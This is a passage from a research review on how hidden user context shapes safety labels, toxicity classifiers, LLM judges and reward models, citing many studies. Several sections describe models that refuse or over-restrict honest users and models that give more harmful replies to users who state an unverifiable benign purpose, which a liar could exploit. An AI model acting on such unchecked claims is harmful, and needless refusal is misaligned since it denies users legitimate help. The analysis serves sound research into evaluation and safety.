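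It is reasonable to expect some drop, because advice to pay off debt quickly may be sensible for someone with savings but harmful for someone who would have to skip medication to afford it. But a judge that reads about illness, debt and isolation might also give any reply a lower score, even one that suited the person well. Researchers could test this with replies that an experienced adviser wrote for the vulnerable client. If those scores also fell from 5 to 3, the judge would be reacting to the profile rather than to a mismatch between the advice and the user.

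Kempermann and colleagues treat the similar pattern across three models and two subjects as preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable. But the same judge scored all six combinations, so any bias it had would appear in all six. They acknowledge they didn't check its scores against human experts, and they encourage others to do so.

*CASTLE* (2026), which tests how safely language models reply to students with different profiles, did check its automated judge against human raters. The raters agreed closely with each other, and the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.83. Replies scored as safer when the model had more information about the student, though some risk remained. The high correlation shows that the judge ranks replies much as people do, but it wouldn't reveal whether the judge took an extra point off every reply to a vulnerable user. It therefore couldn't confirm a drop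 of the size Kempermann and colleagues found.

In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to the question itself, so that the models could adapt their advice. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge that didn't see the user's profile. The researchers found no significant difference between adding the facts users would volunteer and adding those professionals consider important, although they had expected the users' facts to help less. The two lists were similar. Of the five facts users said they would be most likely to mention, an average of 4.5 for health and 3.75 for money were also among the professionals' top five. People may reveal less in practice than they say they would in a survey.

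Evaluators sometimes withhold the user's situation on purpose. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 doctors rated the safety of chatbots' replies to simulated users without being told which vulnerability or intention each user was meant to have. This helps because a doctor told that a user is suicidal may look for faults in replies that would otherwise seem fine, but it also means that a doctor can miss a danger that the visible text doesn't reveal. Having a second group of doctors rate the same replies with the vulnerability stated would show whether people's ratings fall as sharply as o3's did.

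### Automated judges that rarely change their verdict

o3's scores moved by two points, but Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that how readily automated judges respond to information depends on what kind it is. They tested 13 language models that classified users' requests as safe or unsafe.

In one experiment, model judges were given explanations of unfamiliar words or events in 194 English requests. These referred to things from after July 2024, which the judges were unlikely to have seen in training. The explanations improved the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%, and irrelevant explanations did little harm. In a second set of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explaining local terms gave no consistent benefit, probably because most of the judges had already learned them.

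The judges kept the same verdict on more than 70% of the requests in that second set. This is weak evidence of rigidity, because a judge that already interprets a request correctly should keep its verdict. Experiments that changed the rule give stronger evidence, because the researchers knew how many verdicts should change.

Under one altered policy, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information about a sensitive subject was unsafe, so asking where to find help for self-harm would count as a violation. For the multilingual requests, following the new policies would have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. Even if every change was correct, they made at most a third of the required changes. Removing the original safety policy also barely affected accuracy, which suggests that the judges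 had been relying on what they learned in training.

The judges could follow unfamiliar instructions when these didn't conflict with that training. Most of them correctly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Under the altered policies, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts when the researchers removed the word "safety" and asked them to sort requests into class 1 and class 2, though still too few.

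Differences in the tasks help explain why automated raters seem so responsive in one experiment and so rigid in another. Malaviya and colleagues asked which reply better served a user with stated needs, and Kempermann and colleagues asked how risky some advice was for a particular person. Only Alloula and colleagues' altered policies required a model to call something safe that its training had marked as unsafe, or the reverse. But their experiments didn't vary the user's circumstances, so they can't show how readily a judge would change its verdict after learning that a worrying question came from, say, a nurse.

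They recommend that a company with its own safety policy choose a judge that responds well to instructions, but warn that such a judge is also easier to mislead with false information.

### When the context is only a claim

Annotators in these experiments can take the context as true because the researchers made it up, but an AI system usually has only the user's word for it. A rater who is told that the user is a nurse judges whether a reply is safe to give to a nurse, not whether it is safe to give to anyone who claims to be one. If developers train a system on that rating, it may learn to give the same answer to everyone who makes the claim.

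The strength of this objection depends on the harm. Suppose that a share p of the people who make a certain claim are lying, that an honest user gains b from a full answer, and that a liar can use it to do extra harm h. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − p) × b > p × h

If one person in 1,000 is lying, the answer is worth giving as long as the harm that person could do is less than 999 times the benefit to each honest person. An explanation of how parody accounts work would probably meet that standard. But if someone asks how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, the harm could be millions of deaths, and a genuine researcher could turn to colleagues and laboratories instead, so even one liar in a million would be too many.

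The argument is therefore strongest when a single misuse could kill many people and the answer would give the user an ability that is hard to get elsewhere. It also applies to requests that nobody has a legitimate reason to make. Sun and colleagues, whose experiment focuses on context, still label every request in their category of child-related crimes unsafe, whatever the context. The argument is much weaker for information available in any library, because a liar gains little from the reply. It is also much weaker for minor harms, because a strict rule would turn away many honest people to stop very few dishonest ones.

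Some developers combine fixed rules with judgement. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists limited knowledge of the context among the reasons AI models can be unsafe. Fortune (2026) reports that the document also contains hard constraints, including never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. Claude is supposed to refuse that help whatever profession or purpose a user claims.

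A system can also give a limited answer that would be acceptable whoever the user is. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that judges the safety of the reply instead of the user's intentions, and penalises more severe harm more heavily. GPT-5, which had this training, did better than the earlier o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. By contrast, *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) recommends matching the help to the intent a request expresses, with full help for benign intent, limited help for unclear intent and a refusal for malicious intent. It also found that small changes in wording could flip a model's behaviour, which is a practical reason not to rely too much on how users describe themselves. In the experiment by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, limited answers that gave general information without usable details cut people's negative reactions by more than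 half compared with flat refusals.

Language models respond to purposes they can't check. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 398 harmful-looking requests, with benign purposes adapted from Sun and colleagues' contexts. In one case, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure and explains that they are taking a course on social media marketing. When a request came with its purpose, the models gave roughly two to three times as much of the information an honest user would need. An automated judge's harm ratings changed much less, by between −0.2 and +0.8 points on a five-point scale.

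In longer conversations, explaining the purpose had a clearer downside. The most harmful reply's average harm rating was 0.4 to 1.3 points higher, depending on the model, when the user explained the purpose than when the user only rephrased the request, complained or made small talk. All the simulated users had honest purposes, but someone with a dishonest one could type the same explanation and get the same replies.

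Better verification would weaken the objection for some claims. *πCreds* (2026) proposes credentials in which a language model examines a person's data and confirms a fact about them without revealing the data. Such a system might one day confirm that a user is a nurse, but confirming what the nurse intends to do with the answer would be harder.

Claims that call for more caution need much less checking. If a user says they are recovering from an eating disorder, a system can leave calorie targets out of its diet advice without asking for proof. If the claim is false, the user gets a more careful reply than they needed and nobody else is at risk. This applies to most of the vulnerable users in the experiment by Kempermann and colleagues, because bad advice about debt or medication is likely to hurt the person who receives it. The possibility that users might lie about their circumstances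 is therefore no reason to hide those circumstances from the people or models that rate the advice.

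## What do classifiers and reward models learn from labels given without context?

A model trained on labels given without context can learn the annotators' assumptions about the missing context. Researchers first looked for effects of these assumptions in toxicity classifiers and initially found hardly any.

### Classifiers that read the previous comment

Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained some classifiers on Wikipedia comments that annotators had judged without context, and others on comments judged with it. Some classifiers received only the target comment, while others also received the previous one. All of them then predicted labels given with context. The table shows their AUC, on which guessing would score 50%. BERT is a language model from Google.

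| Classifier | Trained on labels without context | Trained on labels with context |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, target only | 56.5% | 56.4% |
| Small network, with previous comment | 56.1% | 58.0% |
| BERT, target only | 75.9% | 73.5% |
| BERT, with previous comment in the same input | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| BERT, with a separate network for the previous comment | 74.6% | 74.5% |

Neither the extra input nor the better-informed labels helped consistently. The researchers also tested Perspective and a version of BERT trained on 100,000 news comments. Both had been trained on labels given without context. Adding the previous comment to the input raised Perspective's score from 79.3% to 81.9% and BERT's from 78.1% to 81.7%, but neither gain was statistically significant.

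Pavlopoulos and colleagues think context made no difference to their classifiers because so few comments depend on it, about 5% in their smaller experiment. But AUC compares toxic comments with harmless ones, and context-dependent comments weren't rare among the toxic ones. Of the 16 comments that annotators there called toxic with context, nine had looked harmless without it. Some of those nine were probably noise, but the rest should have given a classifier that used context well a clear advantage.

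The small number of toxic comments is a better explanation for why context didn't improve the classifiers. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments judged with context were toxic. The researchers used 60% of the data for training and 20% for testing, which left about 90 toxic comments for training and about 30 for testing. The standard errors were as large as 3.9 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of several points. It is therefore weak evidence that context doesn't help.

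### Why rare comments disappear in an average

When few comments depend on context, a single average over all comments can hide how much context helps a classifier. Suppose a test has 1,000 comments, and the right label for 50 of them depends on context. A classifier given only the target comment labels 900 of the other 950 correctly, but only 15 of the 50, so its accuracy is 91.5%. A classifier also given the previous comment gets 35 of the 50 right. This raises accuracy on those comments from 30% to 70%, but overall accuracy by only two points. If the extra text also causes 20 more errors on the other comments, the overall gain is zero.

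Xenos and colleagues looked at context-sensitive comments separately. They ran Perspective on their news comments with and without the previous comment and compared its scores with the judgements of annotators who had seen that comment. Including the previous comment made no visible difference over the whole dataset. It reduced the error only for comments whose toxicity scores differed by at least 20 points between annotators who had seen the previous comment and those who had not.

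Perspective's error was also larger on comments that were more sensitive to context, whether or not it received the previous comment. This follows almost by definition, because a classifier that perfectly reproduced the labels without context would differ from the labels with context by exactly the comment's sensitivity. Xenos and colleagues give much the same explanation, which is that Perspective learned from annotators who hadn't seen the conversation.

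Perspective may have improved on sensitive comments without understanding the conversation. Context lowered annotators' toxicity ratings for about two and a half times as many of these comments as it raised them for, so anything that lowered Perspective's scores would have reduced its error on most of them. A civil previous comment might lower the scores just by diluting the insults. Researchers could check this by replacing the real previous comment with an unrelated civil one and seeing whether the error falls as much.

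### High scores on easier labels

When Menini and colleagues trained BERT on single tweets from their dataset, with labels given without context, it reached an F1 score of 0.893, averaged over the abusive and harmless classes. When they added earlier tweets as input and used labels given with context, it reached only about 0.76. F1 fell most for the abusive class, from 0.83 to between 0.55 and 0.57.

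Abusive tweets were rarer in the labels given with context, which could have made them harder to learn, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 800 abusive tweets in each dataset. The gap remained (0.903 against 0.77 to 0.78). The number of earlier tweets BERT received made no consistent difference.

The two versions of the classifier had to predict different labels, so the lower score doesn't show that context harmed the classifier. Labels given without context are easier to predict because they follow swear words so closely. If 15% to 20% of the tweets contain a profanity, the correlations that Menini and colleagues report imply that a rule calling every tweet with a profanity abusive would score about 0.81 on the abusive class for labels given without context, nearly as well as BERT. On labels given with context, the same rule would score about 0.45, well below BERT. BERT therefore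 needed to learn little more than which words are profane to get its high score without context.

A classifier that perfectly reproduced the labels given without context would have an F1 of only 0.53 on the abusive class when tested against the labels given with context, because context changed so many of the abusive labels. That is slightly below the score of a BERT model trained on the labels with context.

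Menini and colleagues didn't give BERT the tweet alone when testing it on labels given with context, so their results can't show whether the earlier tweets helped it. *Context Matters* (2025), however, found that information from the previous tweet substantially improved four types of classifier. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) lists three earlier papers in which article titles, usernames or previous comments raised F1 by two to six points.

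### Where language models stand

Large language models contain a lot of knowledge about the world, which might make up for some missing context. Brook and Markov used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to write background information for tweets from known hate groups, without stating in the prompt that the purpose was to detect hate speech. They then trained a small classifier on the tweets and the background together.

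The best version scored 0.75, compared with 0.72 for the tweet alone. The way the classifier combined the background with the tweet mattered as much as having the background, because other ways of combining the same two texts scored between 0.71 and 0.73. One of these, adapted from a method by Bourgeade and colleagues (2024), scored 0.71, lower than the tweet alone, although the original method had generally done better in its own tests than pasting the texts together. Gemini also had only the tweet as input, so it could explain a coded phrase but couldn't report what the previous speaker had said.

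*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, concludes that large commercial models can agree closely with human moderators on explicit toxicity. Models do worse where context matters. For Suvarna and colleagues' invented conversations, nine general-purpose and moderation models have results for both the posts with context and the whole test, and all nine were less accurate on the posts with context. GPT-4o, for example, got 64.2% of the posts with context right and 67.9% of all posts.

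Training on labels given with context made a small model much more accurate. When the researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on their own labels, its accuracy on posts with context rose from 59.2% to 74.5%. Assuming the test had the same mix of posts as the full dataset, its accuracy on posts without context rose only from about 73% to 76%, so nearly all the improvement came from posts with context.

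GPT-4o wrote the contexts for both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned how GPT-4o writes harmful and harmless conversations. On the real Reddit replies that Yu and colleagues collected, the same training raised F1 only from 49.7% to 53.8%.

A model can also use context in a way that people don't. Yue and Vance had language models label news comments with and without the previous comment. When Anthropic's Haiku was given the previous comment, it flagged 73% of toxic replies to civil comments and 69% of toxic replies to toxic ones. For Alibaba's Qwen, the figures were 27% and 17%. Haiku showed no such drop when it was given the reply alone (65% and 68%). These models seem to rate a toxic reply as milder when it follows an equally toxic comment. Human annotators who saw the previous comment found toxicity more concentrated in replies to toxic comments, although a stricter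 standard may explain some of that.

This matters more as language models do more of the labelling. For *ToxiREX*, GPT-4o labelled 125,000 comments within their threads, and a smaller model trained on these labels kept much of GPT-4o's performance. GPT-4o had also selected the threads, keeping the roughly 10% it classified as toxic. People labelled the test comments, but these came from the same selected threads. Any toxic thread that GPT-4o failed to flag would therefore be missing from both the training data and the test data.

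### How a preference becomes a reward

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, describes the standard method for turning raters' choices between two replies into rewards. It uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for two replies, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Rearranging gives

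ln(P / (1 − P)) = r(A) − r(B)

The left side is the log-odds of preferring A. If raters are evenly split, the log-odds are zero and both replies get the same reward. If 73% prefer A, its reward is one point higher than B's. Training adjusts the rewards until they fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

Suppose a user asks for a threatening speech. Reply A is a full villain's speech, and reply B is a softened version. If raters know that the speech is for a story, 90% prefer A. If they know that the user means to send it to someone, 5% do. In reality, 70% of these requests are for fiction, but raters who see only the request assume fiction just 40% of the time. A then wins

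0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 39%

of the comparisons, which makes its reward 0.45 points lower than B's. If the raters had guessed the right mix, A would have won 64.5% and its reward would have been 0.60 points higher.

The raters and the reward model may be given different information. The table shows the reward gap, r(A) − r(B), that the model would learn from a very large number of comparisons.

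| What raters see | What the reward model sees | Gap for fiction | Gap for sincere requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | Request only | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Request only | Request and purpose | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Request and purpose | Request only | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Request and purpose | Request and purpose | +2.20 | −2.94 |

If only the reward model is given the purpose, it learns to ignore it, because the raters' choices didn't depend on it. If only the raters are given the purpose, their choices reflect the actual mix of situations, but the model still has to use one ranking for everyone.

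Guessing the wrong mix of situations and averaging over them are separate errors. An AI system that followed the −0.45 gap would always give the softened speech, and would match an informed rater's preference 35.5% of the time. With the correct mix, it would always give the full speech and match 64.5% of the time. Only a system that distinguished fiction from sincere threats would reach 91.5%. Collecting more labels of the same kind would fix neither error, because it would only measure the same 39% more precisely.

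The raters' agreement wouldn't reliably reveal the problem either. If each rater guesses independently, two of them will choose the same reply only 52% of the time, which is low enough to raise suspicion. But if they all assume that the threat is sincere, they will agree about 90% of the time. The labels will then look excellent, and the reward model will strongly favour the softened speech even though most users are writing fiction.

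### What the reward model averages

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a reward model learns when its input omits some of what influenced the raters. The paper defines this hidden context broadly, to include the user's income, the rater's identity and the instructions the rater received, if any of these affected the choice but weren't given to the reward model.

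They proved that the standard method ranks replies by their *Borda count*, a voting rule in which a candidate's score depends on how often voters place it above each of the others. For a reply a in a set of n replies, the score is

BC(a) = (1/n) × the sum, over all replies b, of P(a preferred to b)

where a reply compared with itself counts as a half. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of replies comes up equally often.

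With only two replies, the one that wins more comparisons gets the higher reward. With more, a reply can get the highest reward even though most raters prefer another. Suppose raters compare the full speech (A), the softened speech (B) and a refusal (C). 60% of them have fiction in mind and rank the replies A, B, C, while the other 40% have a real threat in mind and rank them B, C, A. A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, an average of 60%. B beats A in only 40%, but beats C every time, an average of 70%. The reward model will therefore rank the softened speech highest, although most raters prefer the full speech, which would have come first without the refusal.

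Comparisons also leave out how much a reply matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly benefits most users and badly harms those who need the money.

No method can fix this from comparisons alone. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 20 units. Mentioning it then produces an average gain of 3.2 units. If the low-income students gained only two units, there would be an average loss of 0.4 units. But the comparisons would be identical in both cases, with 80% against mentioning the grant and 20% for it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that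 a method that uses only comparisons can't always recover the average benefit.

The researchers also show that the reward model will still rank replies by their average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply. A rater's mood might work roughly like this, but the purpose of the threatening speech raises the value of one reply and lowers the value of the other.

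### Detecting that something is missing

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method gives each reply a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. If raters disagree about a reply in ways that the visible text can't explain, its range will be wide. For a whole dataset, they calculate

r² = variation between replies / (variation between replies + average variation within a reply)

where the variation between replies refers to their average rewards. A low value suggests that hidden context had a large effect.

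They tested this on a public dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful and honest reply in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model wasn't given the instruction each rater had followed. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. In the other version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower r² for the combined data revealed the mixture in both versions. However, a single value can't show how much context is missing, since the first version gave 0.53 for the combined data and the second gave it for the harmlessness data alone.

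The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an AI system into giving a harmful reply. They counted how often each model gave the harmful reply a higher reward than a safe one. The table shows the results for the version with the lower r² values.

| Training data and method | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
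| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of rewards, ordinary score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, range of rewards, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is a value near the bottom of a reply's range, so it penalises replies that some raters would strongly dislike. Being cautious about replies with a wide range reduced the preference for harmful replies, which learning a range didn't do by itself.

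Caution works well here because a harmful reply is worse than an unhelpful one. But it would probably mean favouring the softened version of the threatening speech for everyone, including the 70% of users who are writing fiction. The method can show that raters used different standards or imagined different situations, but it can't identify a particular user's situation.

### Reward models that ignore the context they get

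Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide a reward model's task into working out the context and then judging the replies in that context. They prove that the total error can't exceed the sum of the errors in these two steps. If c is the true context and ĉ is the model's guess, then

error ≤ |true gap in c − estimated gap in c| + |estimated gap in c − estimated gap in ĉ|

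Suppose the threatening speech is for a story, where the true gap is 2.20. The model estimates a gap of 2.0 for fiction and −2.5 for sincere threats, but it misclassifies the speech as a sincere threat. Of the resulting error of 4.7, only 0.2 comes from its estimate for fiction, and the other 4.5 comes from using the wrong context. Better estimates for fiction would therefore hardly help this model.

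Giving a model context helps only if the model uses it. To test whether models do, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of replies, with two contexts for each pair that reversed which reply was better. In one case, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply, on nutrition and history, suits a student in a nutrition class. The other, on sales and supply chains, suits a student preparing for a business competition. The context was either a short criterion, such as the use of nutritional facts, or a scenario describing the user's situation. Because each reply was better in one of the two contexts, no model could do better than chance without context.

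| Judge | Accuracy without context | With a criterion | With a scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on such pairs | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% / 50.0% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People (100 cases of each kind) | – | 97.0% | 95.0% |

The models did worse with scenarios, where they had to work out what the user needed. Training almost closed the gap between the models and people, but the training and test pairs came from the same process. On a dataset built by other researchers, training raised the Mistral model's score from 67.9% to 78.7%.

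Some models barely responded to explicit instructions. Pitis and colleagues told models to rate worse replies higher because the aim was to find bad examples. The small version of Llama 3 Instruct still chose the normally better reply 86.5% of the time, compared with 88.3% without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo reversed most of its choices, picking the normally better reply 30.9% of the time, down from 85.4%. A normal user would not give such a strange instruction, so this test may exaggerate how often models ignore useful facts.

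In another experiment, a model given no information about users usually chose wrongly for those whose preferences differed from the default. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo choose replies on behalf of five invented users. Without the users' profiles, the trained Mistral model matched these choices 53% of the time on average, but only 31% and 37% of the time for two of the users, which is worse than chance. With the profiles, average agreement rose to 80%.

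Later work has found the same weakness. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), information about a user's values and preferred style made reward models more accurate, but their accuracy never exceeded 75% on cases selected so that a judge with the right context could get them all right. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) gave reward models examples of a user's earlier choices, then swapped the chosen and rejected replies. The models seldom changed their predictions, although they used other information in the examples. They may have relied on which topics the user asked about rather than which replies the user liked.

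Common tests can miss this problem. *RMGAP* (2026) points out that most benchmarks for reward models assume that everyone shares the same preferences. A reward model can score well on such a benchmark while ignoring the information it is given about the user, just as a toxicity classifier can score well while ignoring the conversation.

### Who supplies the labels now?

According to *RewardBench 2*, reward labels may come from people ranking replies or from automated measures, such as comparison with a known correct answer or judgements by language models. A known correct answer removes much of the need for context when labelling arithmetic, but not when labelling advice about debt.

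A rater can also see a whole conversation and still lack context. In the dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, each comparison included the conversation and two options for the system's final reply. A reward model trained on this data received the earlier messages, including any fictional purpose stated there. But it had no information about a medical condition that the user hadn't mentioned, or about whether the rater was looking for the more helpful reply or the less harmful one.

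A language model that applies written principles can replace human annotators and read long conversations at low cost. But it may not use what it reads. Alloula and colleagues found that automated safety judges often kept their usual verdicts when the policy changed. A model judge may also repeat a mistaken assumption in every label, whereas different people might make different assumptions and reveal the problem by disagreeing. The effect of hidden context on an AI system therefore depends on who or what labelled its data, and on how much of the conversation and the user's situation they saw.

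### From a reward model to an AI system's behaviour

There is good evidence that hidden context affects reward models. The proof about the Borda count covers an idealised version of the standard method. In the jailbreak experiment, a reward model scored harmful replies above harmless ones more often when it was trained on labels given under a mixture of instructions than when it was trained on the harmlessness data alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues expect that an AI system trained with such a reward model would give the harmful replies it scores higher, but they measured only the reward model's scores.

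That expectation is reasonable, because training rewards a system for producing high-scoring replies. A small but consistent error in the rewards could therefore become a large one in the system's replies. In the example of the threatening speech, raters preferred the softened version in only 61% of comparisons, but a system trained hard enough on those rewards would produce it almost every time. The error in the final system could be much smaller if developers also use other training data, separate safety rules or several reward models.

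The size of the effect also depends on how often context reverses people's preferences. Pitis and colleagues built their data so that context always reversed them. When Malaviya and colleagues gave human raters more context about ordinary questions, the overall winner didn't change in any of the three comparisons between models. Most pairs of responses may therefore be safe to label without context, and the harm may fall mainly on users whose situation differs from what raters assume.

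Balagopalan and colleagues have shown that changing the question annotators are asked can affect what a classifier learns. A similar experiment could train two AI systems from the same starting model and on the same pairs of replies. Raters would see only the last message for one system, and the whole conversation and the user's situation for the other. Both systems' reward models would receive the full context, so that only the labels differed. Raters who see the full context could then compare the two systems' replies, with separate results for requests where the context changes which reply is better. An average over all requests could hide the difference, as it did for toxicity classifiers.

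## How can labels be collected with the context that matters?

Context can affect labels only if annotators read it. Workers in the Wikipedia experiment ignored longer threads. Pavlopoulos and colleagues added a question to make them read the previous comment, but it may have drawn their attention to toxicity. A neutral question, such as what the previous comment was about, would check that annotators had read it and be less likely to influence their labels.

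### How much context to show

Labels collected with context can also cost more. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, Madhyastha and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.03 to judge a comment alone and $0.06 to judge it with the title and image of the original post. For the 10,500 judgements in each condition, that comes to $315 without context and $630 with it. Context doesn't account for the whole difference, because workers who saw it also had more questions to answer.

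Ljubešić and colleagues say that labelling with context costs about the same as labelling without it. This is plausible for their project because their trained annotators read whole threads and labelled every comment, so the comments they read for context were ones they had to label anyway. But the threads averaged about 108 comments, so if the researchers had picked single comments at random and shown everything that came before, annotators would have read more than 50 comments for a typical label. Labelling whole threads is cheaper, but the 10,759 labelled comments come from only 100 conversations.

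*ToxiREX* split Reddit discussions into chains in which each comment replies to the one before, aiming for five comments per chain, because having annotators read dozens of comments for each label was considered impractical. Annotators also saw the original post. They answered a few screening questions first and skipped the detailed ones if a comment was clearly harmless.

A summary can replace some of the earlier messages. For *CIG* (2026), annotators rated how informative each contribution to a public discussion was. They saw the topic, the three preceding contributions and a summary, written by the language model GPT-5, of earlier points. The researchers then had GPT-5 rate the same contributions with different amounts of context and compared these ratings with the ones it gave using the summary version. The table shows the average differences for debates, on a scale from 1 to 4.

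| Context given to GPT-5 | Difference in novelty rating | Difference in relevance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Three preceding contributions | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Topic only | 0.76 | 0.15 |

GPT-5 needed the earlier discussion to judge whether a point was new, but needed only the topic to judge whether it was relevant. The right amount of context therefore depends on the question. The experiment compares one model with itself, so people might respond differently. The researchers warn that a summary may bias annotators towards whatever it includes.

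For hate speech, showing annotators a video's title may help more than showing them a few more replies, as with the YouTube comment about a bomb, and the title takes only seconds to read.

### Finding the items that need context

A project can save money by showing context only where it is likely to matter. Xenos and colleagues trained BERT to predict how sensitive a news comment was to context, using only the comment itself. It did fairly well, with an AUC of about 80%.

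The researchers then used it to pick 250 comments from the rest of the archive, which holds about two million. Annotators judged each comment alongside the one before it, and 99 of the 250 (39.6%) were sensitive to context, compared with 17.2% in the random sample of the same size. Finding 99 by random sampling would have taken about 576 comments.

Some of this improvement may have nothing to do with context. The annotators who saw the previous comment probably had a stricter standard for "toxic" than the original annotators, so comments with harsh wording would have lost votes anyway. BERT may partly have learned to find harsh wording. But when BERT had picked the target, annotators also said more often that the previous comment had helped them, which a stricter standard wouldn't explain.

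BERT is likely to miss comments that look harmless without context. By the paper's formula, a comment counted as sensitive in these tests only if annotators found it more toxic without context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues also list several comments that seem more toxic in context, including the sarcastic "Great argument!" A predictor given only those two words cannot determine whether they are sincere.

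A predictor could still learn that short replies often need context, and Xenos and colleagues suggest that this may be possible for replies like "NO!!" But their predictor estimates both the direction and the size of the change, so if context makes half of such replies look worse and half look better, the average prediction is zero. Training it to predict only the size would avoid this.

Annotators can also decide when they need context. In *The Perfect Victim*, Habba, Keydar and colleagues (2023) studied how Israeli judges described the credibility of complainants in sexual assault cases. Annotators saw one sentence from a verdict and could reveal the sentences around it, but only if they couldn't decide without them. The software recorded how many they opened. The original sentence was usually enough, so annotators avoided reading distressing descriptions unnecessarily.

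Letting annotators choose whether to open the context only works if they notice that something is missing. Someone who reads "Keep the hell out" may feel no need to look further. To find such cases, a project could take a random tenth of the items that annotators labelled without opening the context and show those items, with their context, to other annotators.

### Letting annotators say that it depends

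Researchers don't learn much from offering "unsure" as an answer. Xenos and colleagues offered it, but annotators used it on only 71 of 10,000 comments. Those annotators could see the previous comment, but people who can't see it may be just as confident when they are wrong. Madhyastha and colleagues let workers skip items, and one worker welcomed the option because they sometimes lacked the "authority" to judge. More context might not have helped that worker, so researchers can't tell from a skipped item what to add.

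Annotators help more if they name the missing fact. For *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators labelled sentences for prejudice against autistic people. They couldn't interpret one sentence about the charity Autism Speaks because they didn't know the event it referred to. They couldn't interpret another because they didn't know who wrote it or in what tone. Looking up the event could fix the first problem, while the second might require the thread or the writer's profile.

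*Closing the Knowledge Gap in Designing Data Annotation Interfaces* (2024), which deals with disaster data, suggests having annotators mark missing context and confusing words before they choose a label. Other projects record what annotators based their labels on. *Corpus-Level Evaluation for Event QA* (2021) gave them a checkbox for when they had relied on other sentences in a document, but the researchers didn't train them to use it consistently and left the answers out of their analysis. *MM-SCALE* (2026) asked people who rated the morality of acts, "What helped you make this decision?"

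Annotators could answer "it depends" to almost everything, because a strange enough fact can change most judgements. Pyatkin and colleagues looked for questions whose answers would strengthen or weaken a judgement, and a labelling project can apply the same test. An annotator who chooses "it depends" should name one missing fact and label the target under two realistic possibilities for it. If the two labels are the same, the fact doesn't matter to the judgement.

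The extra questions can affect the labels. In pilot experiments, Madhyastha and colleagues found that workers might call more comments toxic if they could already see follow-up questions about which parts were toxic. The researchers hid those questions until a worker had chosen "toxic". But workers may then learn that "not toxic" lets them finish sooner. A project could avoid both problems by asking a similar number of follow-up questions after every answer. It should also pay workers for their time rather than for each missing fact they report, so that they have no financial reason to invent one.

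### What to store with a label

Suppose a forum bans threats and plans to hurt people, and an annotator sees the message "Bring the bat tonight. He won't see it coming." The table shows what a complete record might contain.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does this message threaten someone or plan to hurt them? |
| Context shown at first | The forum's rule only |
| First answer | It depends |
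| Missing fact | What the bat is for |
| Label if it is a present | Allowed |
| Label if it is a weapon | Violation |
| Context shown next | Previous message: "Dad thinks we forgot his birthday. Did you get the one he wanted?" |
| Source of the context | Original conversation |
| Final label | Allowed |
| What decided it | The previous message |
| Did the annotator believe the context? | Yes |
| Annotator and date | No. 17, 3 March |

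If the project stored only the message and the final label, a classifier trained on them would learn that the words are harmless. With the full record, developers can also give the classifier the previous message, if it can use it. If the classifier receives only single messages, they can use the two conditional labels and an estimate of how often each situation occurs.

The record should contain the context's text, not just a link to it, because many of the tweets in the Twitter experiment had disappeared by the time researchers looked for them. It should also mark the context as real or invented, so that nobody later mistakes an invented situation for evidence of how people talk.

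### Are invented contexts realistic?

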